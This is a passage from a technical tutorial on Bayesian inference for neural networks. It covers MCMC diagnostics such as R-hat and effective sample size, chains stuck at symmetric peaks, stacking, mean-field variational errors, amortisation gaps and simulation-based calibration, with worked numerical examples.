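ESS = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρₜ)

where ρₜ is the correlation between draws t iterations apart. In the Langevin example, this correlation is 0.5ᵗ for s = 0.1 and 0.95ᵗ for s = 0.01. A chain of 10,000 draws therefore has an ESS of about 3,300 with the longer step and only 256 with the shorter one. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an ESS of at least 400 across four or more chains. They also compute it separately for the 5% and 95% quantiles, because a chain can estimate the middle of a distribution well and its tails badly, and the ends of a 90% interval lie in the tails.

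R-hat, written R̂, compares the spread between chains with the spread within them. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let B/N be the variance of the chains' means, where N is the number of draws per chain. Then

R̂ = √{ [ (N − 1)W/N + B/N ] / W }

If all the chains sample the same distribution, their means nearly coincide and R̂ is close to 1.

In the model with an unknown sign, the same two chains can fail the R̂ test for z and pass it for the product az, and both results are correct. Suppose one long chain settles at a = 2 and another at a = −2, so their draws of z centre on 1.2 and −1.2, each with variance 0.2. The variance of the two means is 1.2² + 1.2² = 2.88, because the formula divides by the number of chains minus one. For z, R̂ is therefore √[(0.2 + 2.88)/0.2] = √15.4, or about 3.9. For az, both chains have mean 2.4 and variance 0.8, so R̂ is 1.0.

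The exact figure depends on the version of R̂. The standard version cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which exposes drift, and gives 3.3 for z. Vehtari and colleagues also replace each draw with its rank among all the draws, converted to a Gaussian scale, which gives about 1.8. These values are far above the limit of 1.01 that they recommend. The older limit of 1.1 proved too loose, because R̂ sometimes fell below it well before the chains had converged.

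They developed the rank version because the standard one can miss serious problems. In each of 1,000 simulations, they ran four chains, one with a third of the variance of the others. The standard R̂ stayed well under 1.1 every time, because it is sensitive only to differences in the means. It also missed a shifted chain when the distribution had infinite variance. Using ranks solves the infinite-variance problem. To detect differences in variance, they compute R̂ again on each draw's distance from the median and report the larger of the two values. They add that the new version "can be defeated too". Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem". They propose computing a version of R̂ for each quantile, which detects some failures that the other versions miss.

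No version of R̂ can detect a peak that every chain has missed. If two chains start at random in the unknown-sign model, both settle on the same sign 50% of the time. R̂ for z is then 1.0, although the chains have missed half of the posterior. The chance of this falls to 12.5% with four chains and 0.2% with ten. These figures assume that each peak attracts half of the starting points. If a peak attracts only 5% of them, all ten chains miss it about 60% of the time.

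### Sampling a network and its latent inputs together

Sen and colleagues applied NUTS to the joint posterior over a decoder's weights and the latent values of all its inputs. Their decoder is W₂ tanh(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, and the noise has variance τ². All weights and biases have Gaussian priors with mean 0 and a shared variance σ², and τ² and σ² have half-Cauchy priors, which allow very large values. The main simulation uses 640 points near a sphere in three dimensions, with a two-dimensional latent value for each point and ten hidden neurons in the network. The decoder has only 63 weights and biases, but NUTS must also sample 1,280 latent coordinates.

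The decoder divided each column of W₁ by its length. This imposed the unit-length constraint that fixes the latent scale, while letting the sampler work with unconstrained numbers.

They also used anchor points, observations whose latent values they fixed in advance. These values came from locally linear embedding, which describes each point as a weighted combination of its neighbours and looks for low-dimensional points that fit the same weights. The embedding's scale conflicts with the unit-length columns, so before sampling they trained an ordinary network to map the embedded anchors back to their observations, and multiplied each latent coordinate by the length of the matching column of that network's W₁. For example, if the column had length 3, a coordinate of 0.5 became 1.5, which has the same effect once the column is scaled to length 1.

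They ran NUTS with random starting weights and judged the results from traceplots of the distances between randomly chosen pairs of latent points.

| Setup | Share of points anchored | Mixing of the pairwise distances |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-length columns only | 0% | Very poor |
| 40 anchors only | 6% | Better, but still poor |
| 120 anchors only | 19% | Still slow |
| 40 anchors and unit-length columns | 6% | Much better, with clear room for improvement |

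For the two setups with unit-length columns, they also ran ten chains and measured the root-mean-square difference between the sampled distances and the true ones, which they knew from the simulation. Without anchors, the errors of most chains did not overlap, apparently because each chain had settled into a different arrangement of the latent points.

Even with 120 anchors, the distances mixed slowly, so simple symmetries can't be the whole explanation. Anchors spread over the plane rule out shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of scale, because any of these would move them, and reordering the hidden neurons doesn't affect the distances. Warping between the anchors may contribute to the slow mixing. So may the strong dependence between the decoder and the latent values, since a small change to the decoder requires hundreds of latent points to move with it.

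It is also unclear why the combined setup worked. It seems to have differed from the 40-anchor run in both the constraint on the columns and the scaling of the anchors, since Sen and colleagues describe rescaling the anchors only for the combination. The rescaling alone might have helped. A run with rescaled anchors and unconstrained columns would separate the two effects.

They then applied the combined setup to three real data sets with known classes, which the model did not use.

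| Data | Observations | Measurements per observation | Latent dimensions | Hidden neurons | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* proteins, 8 classes | 336 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Students' study records, 4 classes | 257 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Banknote images, 2 classes | 1,371 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 80 |

For every posterior draw, Sen and colleagues divided the latent points into clusters and noted which pairs of observations fell in the same one. The fraction of draws in which two observations fall together estimates the probability that they belong to the same cluster. This is a sensible quantity to report because it doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered or on rotations and shifts of the latent space. In the protein data, a few of the eight classes were distinguishable. Uncertainty about the clusters was high for the student data and very high for the banknote data. They call the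 mixing relatively good or adequate in all three cases, though they see substantial room for improvement in the student data.

High uncertainty in these results is hard to interpret. The data may contain little information about the clusters, one latent dimension may be too few, or the chains may not have covered the posterior. The known classes provided a check on this, but the comparison with them was only visual.

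### What the sphere experiment leaves open

Anchoring treats an estimate as a known value. In the one-variable example, fixing z at 1.2 for the input with x = 3 would set its variance to 0, although the posterior variance is 0.2. Errors in the embedding also carry over to the decoder and from there to every other latent value. In the sphere experiment, 40 anchors fix only 0.4% of the pairwise distances outright, but 12% of all pairs include at least one anchor. The posterior therefore assumes that the embedding is right, and its intervals are probably too narrow.

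Agreement between chains is also weaker evidence when the chains share the same anchors, because part of the agreement comes from the embedding rather than the data. This matters particularly for a sphere because its surface is not intrinsically flat, and Syrota and colleagues proved that a flexible decoder leaves Euclidean latent distances undetermined for such surfaces. A decoder with ten neurons is less flexible than the proof assumes, but the anchors may still account for much of the agreement. Repeating the analysis with several random sets of anchors, or with a different embedding method, would have measured the anchors' influence.

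Traceplots are also a weak test of identifiability. Sen and colleagues took poor mixing as a sign that the distances might be unidentified, but an inefficient sampler can mix slowly even when the data determine a quantity exactly. If the chain stays at one of several equivalent peaks, an unidentified quantity can also produce a traceplot that looks well mixed. Sen and colleagues reported neither R̂ nor effective sample sizes, which would at least have made the four setups comparable.

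The larger gap is that Sen and colleagues did not fit a VAE to any of their data, although they turned to MCMC because they considered VAEs' uncertainty estimates inaccurate. They also did not score predictions on held-out observations or check how often their posterior intervals contained the true distances, which they knew for the sphere. The study is good evidence that sampling the posterior of a model like theirs is difficult even at a very small scale, and that constraints and anchors make it easier, but it provides no evidence that the resulting uncertainty estimates are better than a VAE's.

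### Why a chain stays near one peak

A chain usually visits only one of the equivalent peaks that correspond to different orderings of the neurons. Rügamer explains this theoretically for samplers whose updates treat all neurons alike and depend smoothly on the current weights. Under these assumptions, two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates and can never separate. Settings with such identical neurons form the boundaries between regions of weight space that belong to different orderings, and he uses an earlier theorem to show that a chain that starts inside one region almost surely never reaches a boundary. NUTS doesn't satisfy the assumptions exactly, because it draws a new momentum at each iteration, but its chains also rarely switched orderings in his experiments. SGLD behaved similarly.

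This is harmless if the reported quantity, such as a prediction, is the same at every peak, because averaging over one ordering then gives the same result as averaging over all of them. If a chain visits only one peak, neuron 3 also keeps the same role throughout the run, so the analyst doesn't need to align samples within the chain. Problems arise when the analyst compares neuron 3 across chains or treats the spread of a weight in one chain as its full posterior spread. In the unknown-sign model, one chain gives a variance of 0.2 for z, but the full posterior variance is 1.64.

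The danger is that a chain may be stuck at a peak that has no equivalent elsewhere. Papamarkou and colleagues found examples of both kinds in very small networks, with 9 to 29 weights and biases. They ran ten chains per sampler and kept 100,000 draws from each. On one data set, the same weight stayed near 8 throughout one Metropolis chain and near −8 throughout another. The researchers attribute this to symmetry. The HMC results below use a version of R̂ that covers all the weights at once, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3.9 above.

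| Data | R̂ | Average ESS of a single chain | Average test accuracy of a single chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy exclusive-or | 13.87 | 25,448 | 74.75% |
| Diabetes | 1.0001 | 718 | 80.38% |
| Penguins | 1.61 | 3,127 | 100% |
| Hawks | 1.44 | 1,838 | 98.03% |

The penguin and hawk networks predicted the species almost perfectly even though their chains had not converged. But accuracy is a lenient test because it depends only on which species gets the highest probability, not on whether that probability is right.

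In the exclusive-or problem, the correct label is 1 if exactly one of two noisy inputs is close to 1. Papamarkou and colleagues mapped the predictions of two HMC chains over a grid of inputs. Each chain had learned roughly half of the correct labels and was highly uncertain about the rest, and the two had learned different regions. The chains were therefore not equivalent, and either one alone would have been misleading. A third sampler ran ten linked chains that could swap their current states, so each could reach states the others had found. It raised accuracy to 87.58%, with an R̂ of 2.29.

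The exclusive-or chains also had by far the highest ESS in the table, despite having the worst R̂. This is possible because the researchers calculated ESS for each chain separately and then averaged the results. A chain that moves quickly around one peak has a high ESS even if it has missed the others. Vehtari and colleagues warn about this and combine all the chains in their formula. If the chains are stuck at separate peaks, this combined ESS falls to roughly the number of peaks found, which would be about 2 in the unknown-sign example.

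For networks, the usual diagnostics can wrongly signal either failure or convergence. R̂ on the weights can stay high indefinitely because of symmetries, even after the predictions have converged. Rügamer observed this in a 40-neuron network, where uncertainty in the weights hardly changed as the data grew while a convergence measure based on predictions kept falling. Subtracting the variation due to redundant neurons made the weight-based diagnostic more accurate. R̂ can also be close to 1 because all the chains have missed the same peak, or because an anchor or constraint has forced them to agree. A network also has too many quantities to inspect one by one. The sphere experiment alone has 204,480 pairwise distances, and Sen and colleagues plotted a random few of them.

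It is better to compute R̂ and ESS for the exact quantity to be reported and for predictions on held-out inputs. Another check is to compare the log posterior density of the draws across chains. Equivalent peaks have the same density, so chains that settle at clearly different log densities can't be sampling relabelled versions of the same peak.

### What to do with chains that disagree

If chains disagree about an identifiable quantity, running them for longer often won't fix the disagreement. Using the same computing time to run more chains is usually better, because a chain with a new starting point may reach a posterior peak that the others missed.

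Better starting points also help. Rügamer trained a separate network for each chain with an ordinary optimiser and started sampling from the result, so the chain didn't have to search for a region that fits the data. When data were scarce, sampling from these starts usually improved on the trained networks. With 64 observations and five neurons, it reduced the prediction error from 0.281 to 0.220. With 40 neurons, however, the error rose from 0.258 to 0.299, and with 2,048 observations sampling made almost no difference to networks of ten or more neurons. Optimised starts also make mixing harder to diagnose, because R̂ works best when the chains begin in widely scattered places, and these starts include only peaks that the optimiser tends to find.

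Even when the chains cover every peak, the analyst must decide how much weight to give each chain. With equal weights, the result depends on where the chains happened to start. If eight chains reach one peak and two reach another, those counts are a poor guide to the posterior probability of each peak. Computing that probability requires integrating over the region around each peak, which is difficult for the same reasons as computing the evidence.

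Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that give the best predictions. For each observation xᵢ, they estimate the density pₖ(xᵢ) that chain k would have given it if xᵢ had been left out of the data. They then choose non-negative weights wₖ that sum to 1 and maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(xᵢ)

Refitting the model without each observation in turn would be slow, and a chain might move to another peak when an observation is missing. Instead, the method weights each existing draw by 1/p(xᵢ | θ) to remove the influence of xᵢ, and smooths the largest weights. It adds chains until the total score stops improving. In one example, four of eight chains were trapped at an inferior peak, and stacking corrected the resulting imbalance.

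Stacking deliberately departs from the Bayesian posterior. In another of their examples, half of the data come from a distribution centred on 10 and half from one centred on −10, but the model allows only one centre. With 100 observations, the exact posterior puts almost all its probability on the positive peak, and its predictions miss half of the data. Stacking gives that peak a weight of 0.52. To see why in a simplified version, suppose 52 points lie exactly at 10 and 48 exactly at −10, and each point is 401 times more probable under its own centre than under the other. The posterior multiplies these ratios, so the odds in favour of 10 are 401⁵²/401⁴⁸ = 401⁴, or about 26 billion to one. Stacking instead chooses weights so that the mixture predicts both groups well, and the best weights are close to the share of points in each group.

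This is an advantage when predicting from an imperfect model, but it is less useful for statements about a latent feature, because two chains can predict equally well and still disagree about the feature. The chains with a = 2 and a = −2 give every observation the same density, so changing their weights does not change the score. Yao and colleagues add a weak prior that draws such weights towards equality, and the 50% weight on each sign comes entirely from that prior. It matches the correct posterior probability here because the two signs were equally likely a priori. If the analyst's prior had made a positive sign nine times as likely as a negative one, the posterior probability of a positive sign would be 90%, but the stacking weights would still be 50% each.

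## Fitting a variational approximation and knowing its errors

A variational approximation has no chains that could get stuck, and *Bend to Mend* (Liu and Li, 2025) notes that its convergence is often easier to diagnose than that of MCMC. But even the closest member of the chosen family can understate the uncertainty about one quantity and overstate it about another. Both errors can occur in a model with only two correlated weights.

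### The evidence lower bound

The usual measure of how close an approximation q is to the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z | x)]

where E_q is an average over draws from q. It is 0 if q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. Computing it directly would require the intractable evidence p(x). But log p(z | x) = log p(x, z) − log p(x), and substituting this gives

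log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖p), where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(x, z)] − E_q[log q(z)]

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, requires only the numerator of Bayes' rule. Since log p(x) is the same for every q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The divergence can't be negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound on log p(x), the log evidence.

Blei and colleagues also write the ELBO as the expected log likelihood minus the divergence of q from the prior. In the one-variable example with x = 3, if q is the prior, the expected log likelihood is −7.42 and the divergence from the prior is 0, so the ELBO is −7.42. If q is the exact posterior, with mean 1.2 and variance 0.2, the two terms are −1.50 and 1.12, and the ELBO is −2.62. This equals log p(3), so the divergence of q from the posterior is 0, compared with 4.80 when q is the prior.

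In a real network nobody knows log p(x), so an ELBO of −7.42 could mean either that q is a poor approximation or that the model assigns the data low probability. For this reason, Blei and colleagues say that choosing between models by their ELBOs sometimes works but has no justification in theory. VAE training also adjusts the decoder, so it can raise the ELBO either by making the data more probable or by moving to a decoder whose posterior the encoder can match more easily.

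### Mean-field factors and noisy gradients

A mean-field approximation is a product with one factor for each unknown, q(z) = q₁(z₁) q₂(z₂) … q_m(z_m). A mean-field Gaussian for a million weights has a million means and a million variances. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would also need about 500 billion covariances.

For simple models, coordinate ascent fits these factors one at a time while holding the others fixed. Neural networks usually require gradient ascent, which runs into a difficulty that *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026) describes: the ELBO is an average over draws from q, and q itself changes with the parameters that the optimiser is adjusting. The reparameterisation trick solves this by writing each draw as

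z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise

The distribution of ε doesn't depend on μ or σ, so we can differentiate each draw in the ordinary way. In the one-variable example with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, a draw of ε = 0.4 gives z = 0.9, where the log joint density has slope −5(0.9 − 1.2) = 1.5. This slope estimates how quickly the ELBO rises with μ. The true value, averaged over all draws, is 3.5. Estimates from single draws are noisy but correct on average, so many small steps take μ to 1.2.

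### Errors from sharing one encoder

A standard VAE encoder outputs a mean-field Gaussian. Sharing the encoder across observations adds a second source of error because, as *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, one network may not be flexible enough to produce the best mean and variance for every observation.

Let q* be the best member of the family for a particular input. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the encoder's total error into two parts:

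KL(q_encoder‖p) = KL(q*‖p) + [KL(q_encoder‖p) − KL(q*‖p)]

The first part is the approximation gap, which exists because the variational family is too simple. The bracketed part is the amortisation gap, which exists because the shared encoder doesn't return q* for this input. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates out a third part, the optimisation gap, which arises when training stops before reaching the best available encoder.

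In the one-variable example, the exact posterior for any x is Gaussian with mean 0.4x and variance 0.2, so the approximation gap is 0. If the encoder instead returns a mean of 0.35x with the correct variance, its mean at x = 3 is 1.05 instead of 1.2, and the divergence is 0.06. At x = 6 its mean is 2.1 instead of 2.4, and the divergence is 0.23, four times as large. The encoder returns the same variance for both inputs, so its output doesn't indicate that it is less accurate for the unusual one.

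The amortisation gap is often the larger problem. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both gaps on three image collections. The gaps were about equal for handwritten digits, but the amortisation gap was larger for pictures of clothing and much larger for colour photographs. A bigger encoder reduced the total error, mainly by shrinking the amortisation gap.

The choice of what an encoder averages also affects its error. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies encoders that read n data points and average a summary of each. The average discards information about products of features, which the posterior covariance depends on, and this leaves a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the encoder averages the products as well, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n². In experiments, the fitted rates were n^−0.81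 and n^−1.75, respectively.

Another remedy is to start from the encoder's output for an input and take some gradient steps on that input's ELBO. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) describes such hybrids as a compromise between the speed of an encoder and the accuracy of optimising separately for each input. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) notes that many researchers have used this approach with VAEs. Refinement is most attractive when an analyst needs accurate values for a few important inputs, because it then adds little computing time. However, it can't reduce the approximation gap, because even unlimited refinement can do no better than q*.

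### Two correlated weights

Consider a regression y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise in which the two inputs nearly always rise and fall together. The data determine w₁ + w₂ well but contain little information about w₁ − w₂, because an increase in one weight can offset a decrease in the other. Suppose that the posterior is Gaussian, each weight has variance 1, and their correlation is −0.9. (With a prior variance of 2 and a noise variance of 1, this can happen when the inputs have a correlation of about 0.994.)

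Coordinate ascent shows where the mean-field error comes from. If we measure both weights from their true posterior means and write m₂ for the current mean of q₂, the best factor for w₁ is Gaussian with mean −0.9m₂ and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Updating w₂ in the same way multiplies the error in m₂ by 0.81, so the means converge to the correct values with repeated updates. But the variance stays at 0.19, which is the variance w₁ would have if we knew w₂ exactly, so the approximation omits the uncertainty in w₁ that comes from not knowing w₂.

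Each weight's standard deviation is therefore 0.44 instead of 1. A nominal 95% interval extends 0.85 on either side of the mean and contains only about 61% of the posterior probability.

For an input (x₁, x₂), the variance of the prediction due to the weights is x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂ under the exact posterior and 0.19(x₁² + x₂²) under the mean-field approximation. The table uses inputs of length 1.

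| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| Either weight alone | 1 | 0.19 |
| Prediction when x₁ = x₂ | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Prediction when x₁ = −x₂ | 1.9 | 0.19 |

The mean-field approximation gives almost twice the correct variance along the shared direction, where nearly all the data lie, but only a tenth of the correct variance along the other direction. It therefore understates uncertainty about the weights, as variational methods are often said to do, but overstates uncertainty about typical predictions.

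### What a factorised approximation can match

No choice of variances would fix every entry in that table. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, consider three measures of uncertainty:

- The marginal variances are the variances of the individual unknowns, here 1 and 1.
- The marginal precisions are the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix. For a Gaussian, each is 1 divided by the variance that an unknown would have if all the others were known, here 1/0.19 = 5.26.
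- The generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix, here 0.19. It measures the overall volume of the distribution and, for a Gaussian, determines the entropy.

They prove that if the unknowns are correlated, a factorised approximation can match at most one of the three measures. The two weights in the example are symmetric, so it is reasonable to give both the same variance v. The three measures are then v, 1/v and v², and matching them requires v = 1, v = 0.19 and v = 0.44 respectively. The general proof uses the facts that correlated unknowns have a generalised variance smaller than the product of their variances, and that knowing one of them reduces the variance of another. Neither fact depends on how the analyst fits q, so a better optimiser can't make q match more than one measure.

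The choice of divergence decides which measure comes out right. KL(q‖p) averages over draws from q, so q pays heavily for covering places where the posterior density is low, and it ends up too narrow. The reverse, KL(p‖q), averages over the posterior and penalises q for leaving parts of it out. Rényi divergences of order α between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two. Score-based divergences compare the slopes of the two log densities. If both the posterior and the approximation are Gaussian, Margossian and colleagues prove that these divergences always give variances in the same order. For the two weights, their formulas give:

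| Divergence minimised | Variance of each weight | Posterior inside a nominal 95% interval | Generalised variance (true value 0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based, from q to p | 0.10 | 47% | 0.01 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.19 | 61% | 0.04 |
| Rényi, order 0.5 | 0.44 | 80% | 0.19 |
| KL(p‖q) | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Score-based, from p to q | 1.81 | 99% | 3.28 |

An order of 0.5 happens to give the correct generalised variance here. Some order between 0 and 1 always does so for a Gaussian posterior, but the right order depends on the number of unknowns and their correlations, so an analyst can't look it up in advance. With three or more unknowns, the score-based divergences can return variances of zero or infinity.

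Margossian and colleagues then tested the ordering on six distributions with between 2 and 103 unknowns, five of them non-Gaussian. The variances followed the predicted order on three and broke it on the others, including the two largest. The entropies followed the predicted order on all six. But they had no reliable values for the true entropies of the non-Gaussian distributions, so the experiment doesn't show which divergence was most accurate.

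### Predictions near the training data

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which the two-weight result holds for linear regression in general. The noise is Gaussian with known variance σ², the weights have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance 1/α, and the inputs have mean zero. For test inputs distributed like the training inputs, the average predictive variance is then at least as large under the mean-field approximation as under the exact posterior.

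The proof is short. If S is the covariance matrix of the weights under either the exact posterior or its mean-field approximation, the predictive variances at the N training inputs add up to

σ²[P − α × (sum of the diagonal entries of S)]

where P is the number of weights. Mean-field makes the diagonal entries smaller, so it subtracts less and the total is larger. In the two-weight example, σ² = 1 and α = 0.5. The exact total is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the mean-field total is 2 − 0.5 × 0.38 = 1.81. Understating the uncertainty of the weights is exactly what overstates the uncertainty of the predictions.

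Odgers and colleagues also compare the two predictive variances along each principal direction of the posterior. The ratio of mean-field to exact variance always averages 1 across these directions; in the example, the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1. They say they have no intuitive explanation for this, but it means that if mean-field understates the variance in many directions, it has to overstate it severely in a few, which are where the training data concentrate.

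Their most extreme example has P inputs that are always equal. If the prior variance is 1 and the exact variance along the data direction is 0.01, their formula gives a mean-field variance of 0.02 for P = 2 and 0.91 for P = 1,024. In the second case, the approximation stays close to the prior even for predictions that the data determine precisely. In their simulations with 1,024 inputs, mean-field predictions were far worse than those from a single best-fitting set of weights.

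This helps to explain the cold posterior effect, in which Bayesian neural networks often predict better when researchers sharpen the posterior. A cold posterior raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T, with T below 1. In the linear model, this multiplies every mean-field variance by T and leaves the means unchanged. For the two weights, T = 0.53 corrects predictions along the shared direction but reduces the variance along the other direction to 0.1, when it should be 1.9. T = 10 corrects the variance along that other direction but makes the variance along the shared one 19 times too large. Tempering usually means rescaling only the likelihood, which is easier to implement but also moves the means.

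Odgers and colleagues fitted real regression data sets with models built from 500 fixed nonlinear functions of the inputs, so that they could compute the exact posterior. Over 15 splits of each data set, the temperature at which the approximation best matched the exact predictions was below 1 for ordinary test points. It was always higher for test points from a different range of inputs, and often above 1. The theory therefore describes these models well. The evidence for neural networks is much weaker. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on one-dimensional data with a mean-field optimiser, and had no exact posterior to compare them with. The network with 512 neurons per layer gave much wider intervals than the one with 16.

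For a report about a feature, the direction of the error matters more than its average. A mean-field approximation tends to overstate uncertainty on familiar inputs and understate it on unfamiliar ones, where an analyst most needs a warning.

### One Gaussian and two peaks

A simple family can miss multiple peaks as well as correlation. In the unknown-sign model with x = 3, the posterior for z has equal peaks at 1.2 and −1.2, and a single Gaussian can either cover one peak or spread across both.

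If the posterior p has two equal, well-separated peaks and q covers only one, KL(q‖p) is log 2, or about 0.69, however far apart the peaks are. At x = 3 the peaks overlap slightly, and the divergence is 0.68. The best Gaussian spread across both peaks has mean 0 and variance 1.27. Its divergence is slightly lower, at 0.60, even though its centre lies between the peaks, where the posterior density is low.

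If the noise variance is 0.25 instead of 1, the peaks move to about 1.41 and −1.41 and their variance falls to 0.06. Covering one peak still gives a KL(q‖p) of 0.69, but spreading across both now gives about 4.8. The fitted Gaussian therefore covers one peak and has a variance of 0.06, while the posterior variance is 2.05. More precise data have made the approximation much more overconfident. Both peaks give the same ELBO, so the starting point determines which one the Gaussian covers. Minimising KL(p‖q) would give mean 0 and the correct variance for both noise variances, but the density of that Gaussian would be highest where the posterior has almost none.

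The product az still has the right mean and variance, as it does when a chain is stuck near one peak. To approximate z itself, the analyst needs a family of distributions that can have two peaks.

### Repairs and their evidence

Richer families address the problem most directly. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix reproduces the two-weight posterior exactly. Normalising flows, which pass simple noise through a series of invertible functions, can represent curved or skewed posteriors. For posteriors with several peaks, *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (Gunawan, Nott and Kohn, 2025) uses mixtures of Gaussians, built one component at a time. Each step splits the heaviest component in two, keeps the old component's mean and covariance, and optimises the new component and the division of weight between them. Some steps adjust only the part of the new component that describes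 badly approximated latent variables, which takes less computation. In the precise version of the unknown-sign model, a second component at −1.41 would reduce the divergence from 0.69 to nearly 0, provided the optimiser finds that peak.

Changing the divergence is harder than it looks. Minimising KL(p‖q) gives the right marginal variances, but KL(p‖q) is an average over the posterior that we are trying to approximate. Margossian and colleagues had to estimate it from long MCMC runs, and an analyst who has those runs could just use the draws. They could optimise the Rényi divergences reliably only for small problems. They also cite work suggesting that in high dimensions, it is easier to get better results by using a richer family with the usual KL(q‖p).

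A third approach keeps the mean-field fit and corrects its variances afterwards. A method of this kind that Ryan Giordano, Tamara Broderick and Michael Jordan published in 2018 adds a small term t·w₁ to the log posterior, refits, and measures how far the means move. For a Gaussian posterior, the exact mean of each weight moves by t times that weight's covariance with w₁, and mean-field gets the means right. In the two-weight example, the mean of w₁ moves by t and the mean of w₂ by −0.9t, so dividing by t recovers the variance of 1 and the covariance of −0.9. The correction is exact only when the fitted means respond correctly to the added term, and it can't reveal a peak that the fit has missed.

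Liu and Li aim instead for intervals that contain the true value as often as they claim to. Their method raises the likelihood to a power ω between 0 and 1, which flattens the posterior and widens the intervals. To choose ω, they:

1. split the data in half and use the estimate from the first half as a stand-in for the truth;
2. resample the second half many times, refit the approximation each time, and count how often its 95% interval contains the stand-in; and
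3. pick the ω for which this happens closest to 95% of the time.

They prove that the resulting intervals reach the stated coverage as the data grow if, among other conditions, the estimates converge to the truth and exactly one ω gives the right coverage. In 500 simulated data sets at each of several sample sizes from 1,000 to 3,000, the method's intervals for a mixture's proportions had close to 95% coverage, while standard intervals had much lower coverage.

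They also applied it to 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which form a short and a long group. The interval for the larger group's share widened from 0.584–0.698 to 0.538–0.726. The interval for the average wait after short eruptions became about three and a half times as wide, with ω = 0.127, while the interval for the average length of long eruptions didn't change. The true values are unknown, so this example is weaker evidence than the simulations, but it does show that each quantity needs its own ω.

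The two-weight model shows why one value of ω can't correct every variance. Raising the variance of each weight to its correct value of 1 requires ω of about 0.105, which also raises the predictive variance along the shared direction to 1, ten times the exact value. Since ω can't exceed 1, the method generally can't narrow intervals that are too wide. Liu and Li also say that splitting the data makes the results more variable in small samples. The guarantee also doesn't cover the latent value of a single input, because collecting more inputs doesn't make the estimate of that value converge to the truth.

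### When variational results are accurate

Many favourable theorems cover the centre of the approximation but not its width. In *Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions*, Zhang and Gao (2019) bound the expected distance between the variational posterior and the true data-generating distribution by the sum of the exact posterior's convergence rate and the smallest expected KL divergence within the variational family, divided by the number of observations. If the second term is no larger than the first, the variational posterior converges at least as fast as the bound for the exact posterior, but its intervals can still be too narrow. The two-weight approximation has exactly the right means, yet its 95% intervals contain only 61% of the posterior probability.

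Zhong, Mukherjee and Sen (2025), in *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions*, ask the harder question of how close the approximation is to the exact posterior. One of their cases is the standard topic model, in which every document mixes several topics and each word comes from one of them. The latent variables are the topic behind each word and the shares of the topics in each document. For D documents, K topics and n words in total, they prove that the mean-field divergence per word is at most

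C × (DK/n) × log(n/(DK) + 2)

for some constant C, whatever the data and even if the model is wrong. The approximation is therefore accurate per word if documents are long compared with the number of topics. They also give an example with a matching lower bound, so the condition is necessary in general.

But the error per word can be small even when the error in a quantity that depends on many words is large. In their lower-bound example, every topic uses every word equally often, so the text contains no information about the topics. With two topics and a 500-word document, the exact posterior for the first topic's share is the prior, with standard deviation 0.35. The mean-field approximation treats the 500 uncertain topic labels as independent evidence and gives a standard deviation of 0.02. The divergence is about 0.007 per word, yet the interval for the topic's share is roughly 16 times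 too narrow.

Their second model describes networks whose members can belong to several groups. For each pair of members, two latent variables record the groups in which they interact. If links are more common between groups than within them, an observed link makes it likely that the two variables differ, and mean-field can't represent this dependence. Zhong and colleagues prove that in an example with two groups and every possible link present, the error per variable doesn't vanish as the network grows. Treating the two variables as one, with K² possible values, makes the approximation accurate when the number of groups, K, is small compared with the number of members. Similarly, one joint factor for the two regression weights, with three variance and covariance terms instead of two variances, gives the exact posterior. To use joint factors this way, the analyst has to know before fitting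 which unknowns depend strongly on each other.

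## Testing whether the stated uncertainty is calibrated

A 90% interval for a latent value may not contain the true value 90% of the time, even after the chains have converged or the ELBO has stopped rising. The algorithm may have computed the posterior inaccurately, the model may be wrong, or the inputs people care about may differ from those the model assumes. Simulations can check the computation, and comparisons with real data can expose a poor model. But only real cases where the true value is known can show how often the intervals contain it in practice.

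### Simulation-based calibration

The most general check on the computation is simulation-based calibration (SBC), which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It works as follows:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from the model with that value.
3. Run the inference algorithm on the simulated data and take L independent draws from the posterior it returns.
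4. Record the rank of the truth, which is the number of draws below it, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times and check that every rank occurs about equally often.

In the one-variable example, the prior might give z = 0.5 and the noise might be 0.3, so x = 1.3. The exact posterior then has mean 0.52 and variance 0.2. If nine draws from it are −0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.10, the true z is greater than five of them, so its rank is 5. Over 1,000 repetitions, each of the ten ranks should occur about 100 times, and counts from about 76 to 125 are ordinary chance variation.

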